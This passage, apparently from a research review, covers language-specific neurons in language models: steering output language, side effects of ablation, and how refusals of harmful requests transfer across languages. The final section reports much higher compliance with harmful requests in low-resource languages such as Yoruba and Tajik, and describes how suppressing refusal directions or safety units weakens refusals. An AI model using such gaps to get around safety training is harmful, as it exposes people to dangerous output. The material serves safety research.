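Rahmanisa and colleagues tested what the models write by having them translate. They used one prompt that named the target language and another that only asked for a translation "into the target language". The table gives BLEU scores for the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap in word sequences with a reference translation.

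| Target | Language named | Language named, neurons driven | Not named | Not named, neurons driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 30.5 | 29.1 | 0.3 | 25.0 |
| Indonesian | 30.0 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 26.9 |
| Portuguese | 31.0 | 31.2 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Dutch | 14.7 | 14.0 | 0.4 | 11.4 |
| Estonian | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Swahili | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Driving the language neurons has much the same effect as naming the output language in the prompt. If the prompt already names the language, driving them adds almost nothing. If it doesn't, translations into French become nearly as good as with the explicit prompt, but those into Estonian and Swahili remain poor because the model translates badly into these languages anyway. The neurons therefore seem to signal which language to write, while the quality depends on how well the model can already write it.

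The method doesn't always work. When the prompt didn't name a language, driving the Dutch neurons in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 raised the score by only 0.06, although the model reached 21.1 when the prompt named Dutch. In the 2-billion-parameter version, driving the Estonian neurons moved all the Indonesian test sentences towards Estonian, but translations into Estonian stayed at about 0.5 BLEU.

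### Whether steering improves transfer

In cross-lingual transfer, a model applies what it learned in one language to a task in another. Mondal and colleagues tried to improve it by changing the activations of language neurons and by fine-tuning those neurons. Both methods gave at most limited improvements on XNLI, a sentence-inference task, and XQuAD, a task of answering questions from a passage.

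*Language Arithmetics* reports better results than Mondal and colleagues. Besides forcing the output language, the researchers tested translation, XQuAD, XNLI and Belebele, a set of multiple-choice questions about short texts. Adding activations mostly left scores unchanged or improved them by up to 10 to 20 percent, and the gains were more consistent in translation and XQuAD. The researchers attribute the difference to testing a wider range of languages, using addition and not fine-tuning.

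Some of the gains probably came from restoring the answer format. Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers drove the neurons of almost any language, which they suggest could be due to polysemantic neurons. But Llama 3.1 originally scored only 13 percent on XNLI in Urdu, far below the 33 percent expected from guessing, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer. Fixing that would raise the score without transferring any knowledge. Mistral-Nemo scored between 33 and 35 percent in every language on this task, so it had little ability to transfer.

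Rahmanisa and colleagues' results are closer to those of Mondal and colleagues. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, driving the neurons of the test's own language changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points, and driving other languages' neurons usually lowered it. The study used replacement, so adding might still work better. The evidence so far that language neurons can improve reasoning in another language is weak.

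### Neurons and other ways to steer

CLaS-Bench compares steering methods directly. It contains 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, translated by machine and corrected by native speakers. Each method has to make the model answer every question in each target language, whatever language the question is in.

Gurgurov and colleagues score the answers in two ways. The language score F is the share of answers in the target language. For the relevance score R, another model, Qwen3 8B, grades whether an answer is coherent and fits the question, ignoring its language. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2FR/(F + R), which is low if either score is low. One method, for example, produced Danish 85.5 percent of the time but scored only 9.7 for relevance, so its steering score is 17.4.

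These are the averages for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B:

| Method | Language score | Steering score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector in the residual stream | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 67.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 67.3 |
| Direction from a trained classifier | 34.0 | 48.6 |
| Difference vector in SAE features | 29.5 | 42.3 |

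The winning method, often called DiffMean, subtracts the model's average residual-stream vector in the question's language from its average in the target language, then adds a multiple of the difference during generation. It doesn't target specific neurons, yet it does slightly better than LAPE on average. LAPE does better in some languages, including Hindi and Persian, but much worse in Danish, where its language score is 38.2 compared with DiffMean's 92.8. Of the 412 Danish neurons, 344 also count as Norwegian, so activating them doesn't determine which of the two languages the model writes in.

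The comparison with prompting is less reliable. When told to respond in English, the model did so only 3.7 percent of the time, and since one question in 32 was already in English, it almost never switched from another language. This is surprisingly poor for an instruction-tuned model and may point to a problem with the prompts. Gurgurov and colleagues also chose the best layer and strength for each steering method, apparently on the same benchmark, but tried only one wording for each kind of instruction. Even so, instructions did much better than neurons in several languages with little training data, scoring 80.3 in Georgian and 68.7 in Maltese, compared with 27.4 and 20.8 for LAPE.

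The SAE result may also be too low. Gurgurov and colleagues found that a strength of 15 worked best, but they list 5 as the setting for the main comparison. The method changes many features at once, so it doesn't test whether changing a single feature is enough to switch the output language. Gurgurov and colleagues describe work by Chou and colleagues in which changing one SAE feature in a middle or late layer switched the language in up to 90 percent of cases and preserved the meaning.

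### Where the output language becomes fixed

Steering can work in many layers, so its success doesn't show which layers normally set the output language. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, investigated this with translation prompts that end in the name of the target language and a colon. They took the residual-stream vector at the colon in a prompt the model translates well and copied it, one layer at a time, into a prompt it translates badly. For example, they copied the vector from a Hindi-to-English prompt into a Kashmiri-to-Chinese prompt for the same sentence.

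They also copied vectors from prompts with a different sentence. If these vectors turn the output into English as well as vectors from the same sentence do, they must carry the choice of language regardless of the sentence's content. If only vectors from the same sentence improve the answer, those vectors carry content.

In Gemma 3 4B, copying vectors from one run into another had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16, vectors from English translations made most outputs English, regardless of which sentence they came from. Content began to transfer at layer 17. On Belebele questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, copying the vector from the correct run gave 22 percent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 percent at layer 17. Copying vectors from other questions never gave accuracy much above chance.

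The same order appeared in two other models. The last row gives the layer at which the choice between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, began to transfer.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Switch to English | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between related languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |

The last stage is the least certain. In Gemma, copying a vector from a translation into Swedish changed only 12 percent of Nynorsk outputs to Swedish, and the figure for Ukrainian and Russian was 8 percent. In Llama, the switch to English builds up over several layers, so it overlaps more with the transfer of content.

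Qian and Scherrer interpret the early switch as a default to English that the model later overrides. The copied vectors came from prompts that asked for English, so copying alone can't establish a default. The logit lens provides better evidence. In translations from English into Nynorsk, the probability of common English words rose from 0.01 at layer 16 to 0.47 at layer 22 and then fell to 0.03. However, the English source sentences may have contributed to the rise.

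The layer numbers also don't show where the model computes which language to output. The prompt names the target language from the start, so if a researcher replaces the vector at the colon in layer 10 with a copied one, later attention layers can still use the original name. Copying therefore works only at layers late enough that the remaining layers don't undo the change.

These results fit the location of language neurons in Llama 3.1. *Language Arithmetics* finds most of them in layers 17 to 28, with a peak in layers 27 and 28, shortly after the choice between related languages begins to transfer. The neurons may therefore mostly carry out a language choice already present in the residual stream.

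SAE features did poorly in this experiment too. In Gemma, full vectors turned 76 to 97 percent of outputs into English at the layer where the switch begins. Adding English SAE features, removing those for the original language, or doing both produced English in only 0 to 5 percent of outputs. The SAEs reconstructed the vectors well, so reconstruction error is not an obvious explanation for the difference. These results may differ from those of Chou and colleagues because Qian and Scherrer changed only one token position, before the first word of the answer.

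### Why a switch in language does not show storage

An instruction to respond in Kazakh can change the output language even though it contains no Kazakh vocabulary or grammar. Activating a set of neurons could work in the same way, by triggering the use of Kazakh vocabulary and grammar stored elsewhere in the model.

Successful steering shows that neurons can produce the signal for a language, but not that the model normally relies on them for it. Suppose later layers produce Kazakh whenever the residual stream contains the vector (1, 1). A researcher can create that vector by setting two Kazakh neurons, with output weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), to 1 each. Setting a third neuron with output weights (0.5, 0.5) to 2 creates the same vector, even if that neuron is never active on Kazakh text.

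The results for languages with little training data make storage an even less likely explanation. LAPE assigns 1,099 neurons to Tibetan, more than four times as many as to Spanish, yet driving them in CLaS-Bench produced Tibetan only 4.2 percent of the time. Driving the Kazakh neurons produced Kazakh 71.4 percent of the time, but the steering score of 28.7 implies a relevance of only about 18, so the model usually wrote in Kazakh but didn't answer well.

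Language neurons may still hold some knowledge of a language, such as which word endings are common. To find out, researchers would have to remove the neurons and test comprehension separately from output, for example by asking the model in English what a Vietnamese sentence means. If the model still understood the sentence but could no longer write Vietnamese, the neurons would mainly serve to produce the language.

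## What ablating language neurons does to other languages and abilities

Removing a model's Chinese neurons may leave its French intact, or it may make the model worse at French or arithmetic. Researchers have to measure these side effects before they can call the neurons specific to Chinese, and the result depends heavily on what they measure.

### Clean perplexity and worse answers

In Tang and colleagues' perplexity matrix, zeroing a language's LAPE neurons raises perplexity mostly for that language. They also applied the same kind of ablation to the largest Llama 2 and had GPT-4 grade its answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Without the Chinese neurons, the grade for French fell from 4.19 to 3.56. The table shows how far each grade fell, with negative values for improvements.

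| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.84 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.61 | 1.69 | 1.22 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
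| Random | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.16 | 0.17 | −0.26 | −0.13 |

All 30 cells off the diagonal show a loss. The average loss in these cells is 0.63 points, almost half the diagonal average of 1.39. Removing random neurons makes no difference on average. Removing the Vietnamese neurons harms French and Spanish slightly more than Vietnamese. The main perplexity matrix comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, but Tang and colleagues report the same diagonal pattern in other sizes, so model size probably doesn't explain the contrast.

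One likely reason is that in a perplexity test the model continues correct text, whereas in generation it continues its own output, including any mistakes. Suppose ablation raises the chance of a serious error, such as a switch to English, from 0.1 to 0.5 percent per token. The NLL rises by only about 0.004, but the chance of at least one such error in a 200-token answer rises from 18 to 63 percent.

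The grades also compress the contrast between diagonal and off-diagonal damage. The French grade can fall by at most 3.19 points, because the scale stops at 1, while perplexity can rise without limit. The ratio of the two kinds of damage would therefore differ between grades and perplexity even if the underlying damage were the same.

### English needs some of the neurons found for other languages

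Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, examined how the damage from ablating language neurons depends on the layer and the task. They counted any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention. They measured how far a layer's output moved when they zeroed a neuron, and assigned the neuron to a language if the effect exceeded a threshold on every document in that language. This rule doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that matters for every language can count as specific to each.

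Zeroing about 0.13 percent of these neurons lowered Mistral's average score for summaries in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 25.8 to 0.21. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons had almost no effect. But the published results only show how zeroing each language's neurons affected that same language, so performance may have collapsed in other languages and tasks too.

Zhao and colleagues also removed each language's neurons from some parts of the model and tested it in both that language and English. They divided the layers into early ones for understanding the input, middle ones for solving the task and final ones for generating the answer. The table shows changes in score, calculated from the published scores, and "other" is the average over the languages whose neurons they removed.

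| Task | Neurons removed from | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other | Mistral, English | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions | Early layers | −1.0 | −7.9 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| Reading questions | Middle layers | −16.6 | −15.3 | −3.9 | −8.6 |
| Maths problems | Middle layers | −13.2 | −9.7 | −7.8 | −7.9 |
| Maths problems | Everywhere except middle attention | −1.4 | −5.3 | +0.2 | −8.0 |
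| Knowledge questions | Middle attention | −24.1 | −9.2 | −10.5 | −8.6 |
| Knowledge questions | Middle feed-forward | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.4 |
| Summaries | Final layers | 0.0 | −0.9 | +0.3 | −1.5 |

Removing another language's neurons from the early layers mostly spares English. This is partly because Zhao and colleagues tuned the layer boundaries to lower Chinese reading scores most and English ones least. In Vicuna, removing the Chinese neurons from the first eight layers lowered the Chinese score by 10.6 points, but removing them from the first six lowered it by only 0.4. German and Spanish, which weren't used in the tuning, lost 9.6 and 3.2 points.

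In the middle layers, by contrast, removing the Spanish neurons lowered Vicuna's English reading score from 57.5 to 29.5. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models reason in English in these layers, whatever the language of the question. Their selection rule allows a simpler explanation: the sets contain neurons shared by all languages. On the knowledge questions, most of the damage to English comes from removing attention neurons, while removing feed-forward neurons in the same layers has little effect.

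A fine-tuning experiment also suggests that languages share neurons. Zhao and colleagues trained only the neurons for Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili, each on 400 documents in that language. The average score in those languages rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the English score rose by 3.5 points without any English training text. They see this as evidence of a clear division of labour between languages, but if the neurons were reserved for one language, training them shouldn't improve English more than that language.

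### Code neurons and arithmetic

In Armstrong and colleagues' damage matrices, removing the neurons for one language or for code hardly affects NLL on the others. They then tested how removing the same sets of neurons affects accuracy on 150 English grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Neurons removed | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
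|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Spanish | 32.0 | 29.3 | 30.7 |
| Chinese | 34.7 | 19.3 | 34.7 |

Ablating the code neurons lowers maths scores by 17.3, 24.0 and 16.0 points more than ablating random neurons. The NLL matrices don't show this large side effect, since the maths problems are in English. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning depends on code neurons. These neurons might also handle digits, symbols and the layout of short steps, which programs and worked solutions have in common. Testing the model on logic puzzles without numbers would help to distinguish between these explanations.

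The random set of neurons weakens the comparison because removing it raised Qwen2.5's score by 5.3 points, or eight problems. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to sampling variability. They call their Qwen results conservative because they subtract the higher random score, but this makes the loss look larger. Compared with the intact model, removing the code neurons lowers Qwen2.5's score by only 12.0 points. In Llama 3.2 and Mistral, however, the losses are larger when measured against the intact model than against the model without the random neurons.

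In Llama 3.2, removing the Chinese neurons lowers accuracy by 10.0 points more than removing random neurons, and removing the English neurons lowers it by 13.3 points more. The Chinese loss is about twice its standard error with 150 problems, so the test is worth repeating with more. The abstract by Armstrong and colleagues puts accuracy without the Spanish or Chinese neurons "at or below random", which sounds as if these sets do no special harm. They suggest that the Chinese loss reflects how much Chinese mathematics was in each model's training data. They give no figures for this, and Qwen2.5 loses only 1.3 points although it comes from a Chinese developer.

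### What steering with features costs

Steering a model toward a language can also have side effects. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, added a single language feature to the residual stream while a model translated English sentences from a prompt that didn't name the target language. Averaged over five languages in Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the feature produced the right language 91 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when a prompt named the language and 45 percent with Kojima and colleagues' language neurons. The translations scored 14.8 BLEU with the feature, 30.7 with the prompt and 11.2 with the neurons.

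Much of the gap in BLEU comes from text after the translation. The steered model often kept going, repeating digits or translating another sentence. BLEU penalizes this heavily, since if 60 words of nonsense follow a perfect 30-word translation, only about a third of the output can match the reference. Zwirner and colleagues therefore consider the translations largely correct. But a published German example begins "Auf Montag, Wissenschaftler", which copies English word order and uses the wrong preposition, so translation errors probably cause some of the loss.

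They also gave Llama 3.1 passages and questions in English and wanted answers in another language, with 100 questions per language. GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Target | Right language: steered | Right language: prompted | Right language: both | Correct among those: steered | Correct among those: prompted | Correct among those: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 38% | 36% | 84% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
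| Spanish | 80% | 29% | 95% | 55% | 62% | 67% |
| Chinese | 82% | 20% | 96% | 58% | 65% | 57% |

Steering and prompting together controlled the language best. Zwirner and colleagues conclude that steering leaves answer quality about the same. The differences in accuracy are small, but the prompted Chinese figure rests on only 20 answers, and some methods may have produced the right language on easier questions than others. The comparison also lacks the model's accuracy when it answers the same questions in English, which would show how much switching languages reduces accuracy. Zwirner and colleagues chose the best of three features for each language using the test questions, so the results may be somewhat optimistic.

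### Components that every language needs

Removing a small set of important components can disable a model altogether. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied layers, looked for the weights in Llama 2 that changed least during fine-tuning on six languages in *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models*. Disrupting such weights, 3 percent of the total in the smaller model, raised perplexity above 25,000 in all 30 languages tested. For English it rose from 8.4 to 25,308, compared with 8.7 after disrupting random weights.

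Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Linguistic Regions in Large Language Models*, found such weights with a more direct measure. They estimated each weight's importance as |gradient × weight|, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero, and summed the values over six languages. Zeroing the top 3 percent raised Chinese perplexity from 8.7 to about 295,000. Guessing uniformly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 32,000, so the damaged model did much worse than chance.

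In the 13-billion-parameter version, resetting one weight to its initial value raised perplexity from 5.9 to 83,224. The weight scales one coordinate of the residual stream before attention in layer 1, which is one of a few outliers with unusually large effects. These outliers also explain most of the damage in the feed-forward blocks. When Zhang and colleagues removed three important coordinates from the feed-forward matrices, perplexity rose to about 34,000, but when they spared two outliers, it rose only to 6.7. Even then, removing ten coordinates raised it to 45, so the remaining coordinates matter too.

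Both teams describe these weights as a core region for linguistic competence. A retraining experiment by Zhang and colleagues casts doubt on that description. They zeroed the top 1 percent of weights, which raised English perplexity above 4 million, and then trained the model on 2,000 Chinese texts. When they let the zeroed weights change during this training, English perplexity returned to 14.4, close to its normal level. Chinese texts can't have taught the model English that quickly, so its knowledge of English must have survived elsewhere. The zeroed weights probably supplied something more basic that the rest of the network needs to work.

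Masking only a few neurons can have similar effects. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025), masking three neurons in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 made it answer simple English questions, such as one about the capital of France, with garbled characters. Lu and colleagues found that masking four neurons was enough to cause a collapse in LLaVA. These neurons were at the matrices that write each feed-forward block's result to the residual stream, two near the start of the network and two near the end. The same four caused the collapse whatever object the image showed.

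If a set of supposed Chinese neurons includes one of these neurons, removing the set will destroy the model's Chinese, and a test on Chinese alone will make the set look essential to that language. A random control will seldom reveal the mistake, because if a model has three such neurons, a random 1 percent of its neurons has only about a 3 percent chance of containing any of them. Researchers therefore need to exclude such neurons before selecting language neurons, as Armstrong and colleagues did using average activation.

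However, filtering neurons by their average activation can exclude too many. A neuron with an activation of 40 on Chinese and zero on three other categories averages 10, so it could be excluded despite being highly specific. Excluding only neurons with a large activation in every category would avoid this.

To exclude shared weights, Zhang and colleagues took the top 1 percent of weights for Russian and dropped from that set every weight that was also in the top or bottom 1 percent for any of five other languages. Zeroing the weights left in the set raised perplexity from 12.1 to 41.4 in Russian and from 9.4 to 22.6 in Ukrainian, but by less than 10 percent in the nine other languages they list. Ukrainian wasn't one of the five languages, so weights that serve both Russian and Ukrainian stayed in the set.

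### Controls for an ablation test

Tests of side effects should include close relatives of the target language. Armstrong and colleagues compared only English, Spanish, Chinese and code, which makes small side effects more likely. Ablating the Spanish neurons and measuring performance on Portuguese and Italian would be a stricter test of whether those neurons are specific to Spanish.

A random control set should have the same number of neurons in each layer as the selected set, because the damage can depend on which layers lose neurons. In Zhao and colleagues' maths test, removing random neurons from all of Mistral's layers lowered its English score by 0.8 points, but removing the same number from the middle layers lowered it by 6.8. Removing other languages' neurons from the middle layers lowered it by 7.8 points, only 1 point more than removing random neurons there. That difference is well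 within the noise for a test of this size.

The random neurons should also match the language neurons in how active they are on the target language and in the size of their output weights. For a Chinese set, good matches would be neurons that are as active on Chinese as the language neurons, but just as active on other languages. Drawing many such sets would show how much the damage varies by chance.

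Zero and mean ablation can give opposite impressions of side effects. Suppose a neuron averages 4 on Chinese and is always zero on four other languages, including French, so its mean over all five is 0.8. Zeroing it changes nothing in French. Setting it to 0.8 adds a weak Chinese signal to every French token, so any harm to French comes from that added signal. If a neuron is about equally active in every language, zeroing it can harm them all, while mean ablation largely avoids this. Reporting both would help identify these cases.

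Task accuracy can fall after ablation because the model comes to prefer one answer option, so tests should check how the model fails. After Zhang and colleagues removed the weights for Arabic, accuracy on an Arabic multiple-choice exam fell from 25.6 to 1.5 percent, compared with a fall from 42.5 to 39.3 percent on an English exam. But the Arabic figures leave out all questions whose correct answer is A, and the removal raised the average probability of A from 0.36 to 0.64. A model that always chose A would score zero on the remaining questions however much Arabic it understood. Shuffling the order of the options and scoring all the questions would show how much of the loss comes from this preference for A.

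## Whether refusals depend on shared or language-specific units

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, largely with examples in English. If refusals depend on units that all languages share, this training should carry over to other languages, but it does so only partly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated 572 harmful requests into 13 languages and measured how often models complied. These are some of the rates, in percent:

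| Model | English | French | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6 | 12.4 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

Script can't explain Yoruba's high compliance rates, because Yoruba uses Latin letters. Yoruba also has little training data, but the amount of data doesn't fully explain compliance. All three models comply more often in Korean than in Thai, although Wang and colleagues list Thai, not Korean, among the languages with fewer resources.

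The size of the gap also depends on how researchers count confused answers. A model that misunderstands the request looks unsafe if they count every non-refusal as compliance, but safe if they count only harmful answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an audit of non-harmful answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In English, 70 percent of these answers were real refusals, compared with 23 to 61 percent in six other languages.

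### One refusal direction

Wang and colleagues define a model's refusal direction as the difference between its average residual-stream vectors for harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction makes the model refuse more often, and suppressing it weakens refusals. A direction computed from English alone affected refusals in all 14 languages tested, and directions computed from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The directions for different languages are roughly parallel, which explains why a direction computed from one language works in others.

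Two languages can share a refusal direction without sharing neurons. Suppose one neuron is active only on harmful requests in English, another is active only on harmful requests in Korean, and both have the same output weights. They write the same vector to the residual stream, so the two languages have the same refusal direction.

Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B. The model complied with 25 percent of harmful requests in Belarusian, 88 percent in Bashkir and 92 percent in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction lowered these rates to 1, 41 and 43 percent. This greatly reduced compliance in all three languages, but made refusals reliable only in Belarusian, where the model already refused most requests.

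Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including Bashkir and Tajik. Ivanova concludes that the refusal direction is universal only among languages in which the model already refuses fairly well. This may be partly because researchers estimate the direction from the difference between the model's vectors for harmful and harmless requests. The model complies with 88 percent of harmful Bashkir requests, so in Bashkir that difference can contain little that relates to refusing. The result is therefore not evidence that Bashkir has its own refusal units.

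### Recognizing harm and refusing

A model may comply because it doesn't recognize a request as harmful, or because it recognizes the harm and doesn't act on it. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation, since harmful and harmless requests are often poorly separated in languages other than English. Ivanova measured the separation with the silhouette score,

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

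where a is a request's average distance to requests of its own kind and b its average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for groups that overlap. It averaged 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) supports the second explanation. It finds that harmfulness can still be read from a model's vectors in languages with little training data, although the signal is weaker than in other languages.

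These findings are compatible because the silhouette score depends on all the differences between requests, most of which have nothing to do with harm. Suppose requests on different topics are typically 14 apart, and harmfulness adds a difference of 2 in a separate coordinate. A harmful and a harmless request are then √(14² + 2²), or 14.14, apart, and the score is only 0.01. A classifier using that separate coordinate would still distinguish harmful from harmless requests perfectly.

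A model could fail to refuse harmful requests in some languages because its harmfulness signal is weaker in those languages. Suppose it refuses when a harmfulness score exceeds 3. If English requests score 5 when harmful and 1 when harmless, it refuses only the harmful ones. If Yoruba requests score 2.5 and 0.5, a classifier can still separate them, but the model complies with both kinds.

Refusing may also involve a step separate from recognizing harm. In a multilingual model tested on English and several Indian languages, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness in English and the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90. However, the change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction, with a similarity of at most 0.10. A model can therefore recognize harm in a similar way across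 languages and still refuse more reliably in some than in others.

### Safety units shared with English

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, looked for individual units behind refusals in Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They call these units neurons, but each is a row or column of an attention matrix, not an element of a feed-forward block. They identified the safety units that Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali each share with English. These make up less than 0.3 percent of all units, and the set differs from one language to another.

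Harmful answers tend to be less common in languages that share more safety units with English. Zhang and colleagues report no correlation coefficient, and one based on so few languages would be imprecise. The amount of training data could also explain the pattern, because more Chinese text might both bring Chinese closer to English inside the model and make refusals in Chinese more reliable.

Suppressing the shared units weakened refusals much more than suppressing random ones, which is better evidence that refusals depend on the shared units. But suppressing all of a language's safety units had a much larger effect than suppressing only the shared ones. Because the full sets are larger, this doesn't show that language-specific units matter more individually, but it counts against the claim that refusals in other languages rely only on units shared with English.

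Zhang and colleagues then improved the models by training only the English safety units, which make up 0.5 to 0.6 percent of the parameters. They trained them on 802 harmful English requests and refusals, translated into other languages. The table gives the percentage of requests that received harmful answers in MultiJail, a multilingual safety benchmark, averaged over seven languages.

| Part of the model trained | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
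|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 19.9 | 31.5 |
| Random units | 5.1 | 19.5 | 13.1 |
| English safety units | 1.6 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
| Whole model | 8.8 | 9.3 | 3.8 |

Training the safety units gives the best result in all three models. In Gemma and Llama, however, training random units gives more than 60 percent of the same improvement, so much of the gain comes from training on translated refusals, regardless of which units are trained. In Qwen3, training random units gives only 4 percent of the improvement.

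The gains also extend to languages left out of the training. When the training data contained no Bengali, Llama's rate of harmful answers in Bengali still fell from 66 to 13 percent on one benchmark and from 73 to 15 percent on another. This is good evidence that refusals transfer between languages, but weaker evidence that the selected units are responsible for the transfer, because nobody repeated this test with random units.

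General ability hardly changed in Gemma and Qwen3. Gemma's score rose from 54.7 to 55.5 on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, and from 79.0 to 79.4 on the MMLU exam. Qwen3 gained 1.3 points on MGSM and lost 0.9 on MMLU. There are no such results for Llama, whose refusals improved most. Training the whole model lowered Gemma's MMLU score to 12.9, below the 25 expected from guessing, which makes it a less useful comparison.

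After training, the other languages shared more safety units with English, and Zhang and colleagues credit this overlap for the improvement. But the training data contained refusals in several languages, which could have increased both the overlap and the refusals. Training on harmless translations alone would be a better test. If that increased the overlap and the models refused more reliably without having seen new refusals, the sharing would be the likely cause.

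### When safety features carry a language

A unit that affects refusals may also affect which language the model writes. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined this with SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, using eight languages (English, Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi). For each layer and language, the study compared three sets of five features: those most associated with harmful answers, with safe answers and with the language itself.

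They use two measures of how closely two sets of features are related. Jaccard overlap counts only identical features, while similarity of direction also counts different features that write similar vectors to the residual stream. To calculate similarity of direction, they find the highest cosine similarity between each feature in the first set and any feature in the second, then average these values. Suppose one set contains the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other contains (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The sets share no features, so their Jaccard overlap is zero, but their similarity of direction is 0.8.

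Overlap and similarity can differ widely. In the late layers of Qwen2.5, the features for harmful answers in Hindi and those for Hindi itself have an average overlap of 0.09 but a similarity of 0.57. Averaged over the eight languages, the late-layer similarity between harm features and language features is 0.34 in Qwen2.5 and 0.30 in Llama. In Gemma it is only about 0.1, but this is above the roughly 0.02 expected from random directions.

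Upadhyaya and Sikdar conclude that how entangled safety is with language depends on the model's architecture, but the differences they found between models could also come from the SAEs. For Gemma, they used ready-made SAEs trained on the base model, with 16,384 features per layer. They trained their own SAEs for the other two models, with 32,768 features per layer for Llama and 114,688 for Qwen2.5. Since the size of an SAE affects how it divides concepts into features, they would need to repeat the comparison with matched SAEs to show that Gemma itself is different.

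The similarity matters because it may predict side effects. In one experiment, they suppressed the features associated with harmful answers while the models responded in Hindi:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of harm and Hindi features | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Harmful answers before | 27.2% | 50.9% | 10.9% |
| Harmful answers after | 8.2% | 19.6% | 7.5% |
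| Fully fluent answers after | 76.1% | 79.3% | 95.4% |

Llama and Qwen2.5 also wrote much less Hindi after the intervention, while Gemma mostly kept to it. This fits the prediction, but the intervention also reduced harmful answers least in Gemma, so it may have affected that model less overall. The reductions in harmful answers from Llama and Qwen2.5 are hard to interpret because the judges were told to count incoherent answers as safe.

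A second experiment provides better evidence because it compares two interventions in the same model. Upadhyaya and Sikdar replaced Qwen2.5's safety features for Vietnamese with those for Chinese. The share of lines written in Vietnamese fell by 61 percentage points, and harmful answers fell from 19.6 to 15.6 percent. When they chose safety features nearly perpendicular to the language features, the share of Vietnamese changed by only about 1 point, and harmful answers fell to 17.2 percent. Both versions replace the model's own vector with the SAE's reconstruction, so reconstruction error can't explain the change of language. The comparison covers only one pair of languages and one layer, but it suggests that some safety features can be changed without changing the output language, although this reduces harmful answers less.

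In this study, English fits poorly with the idea of a shared centre. Its safety features resemble those of other languages least in the late layers of all three models. In Qwen2.5's late layers, the similarity between English and any other language is at most 0.25, whereas Arabic and Russian harm features reach 0.68. Upadhyaya and Sikdar think this casts doubt on transferring safety from English.

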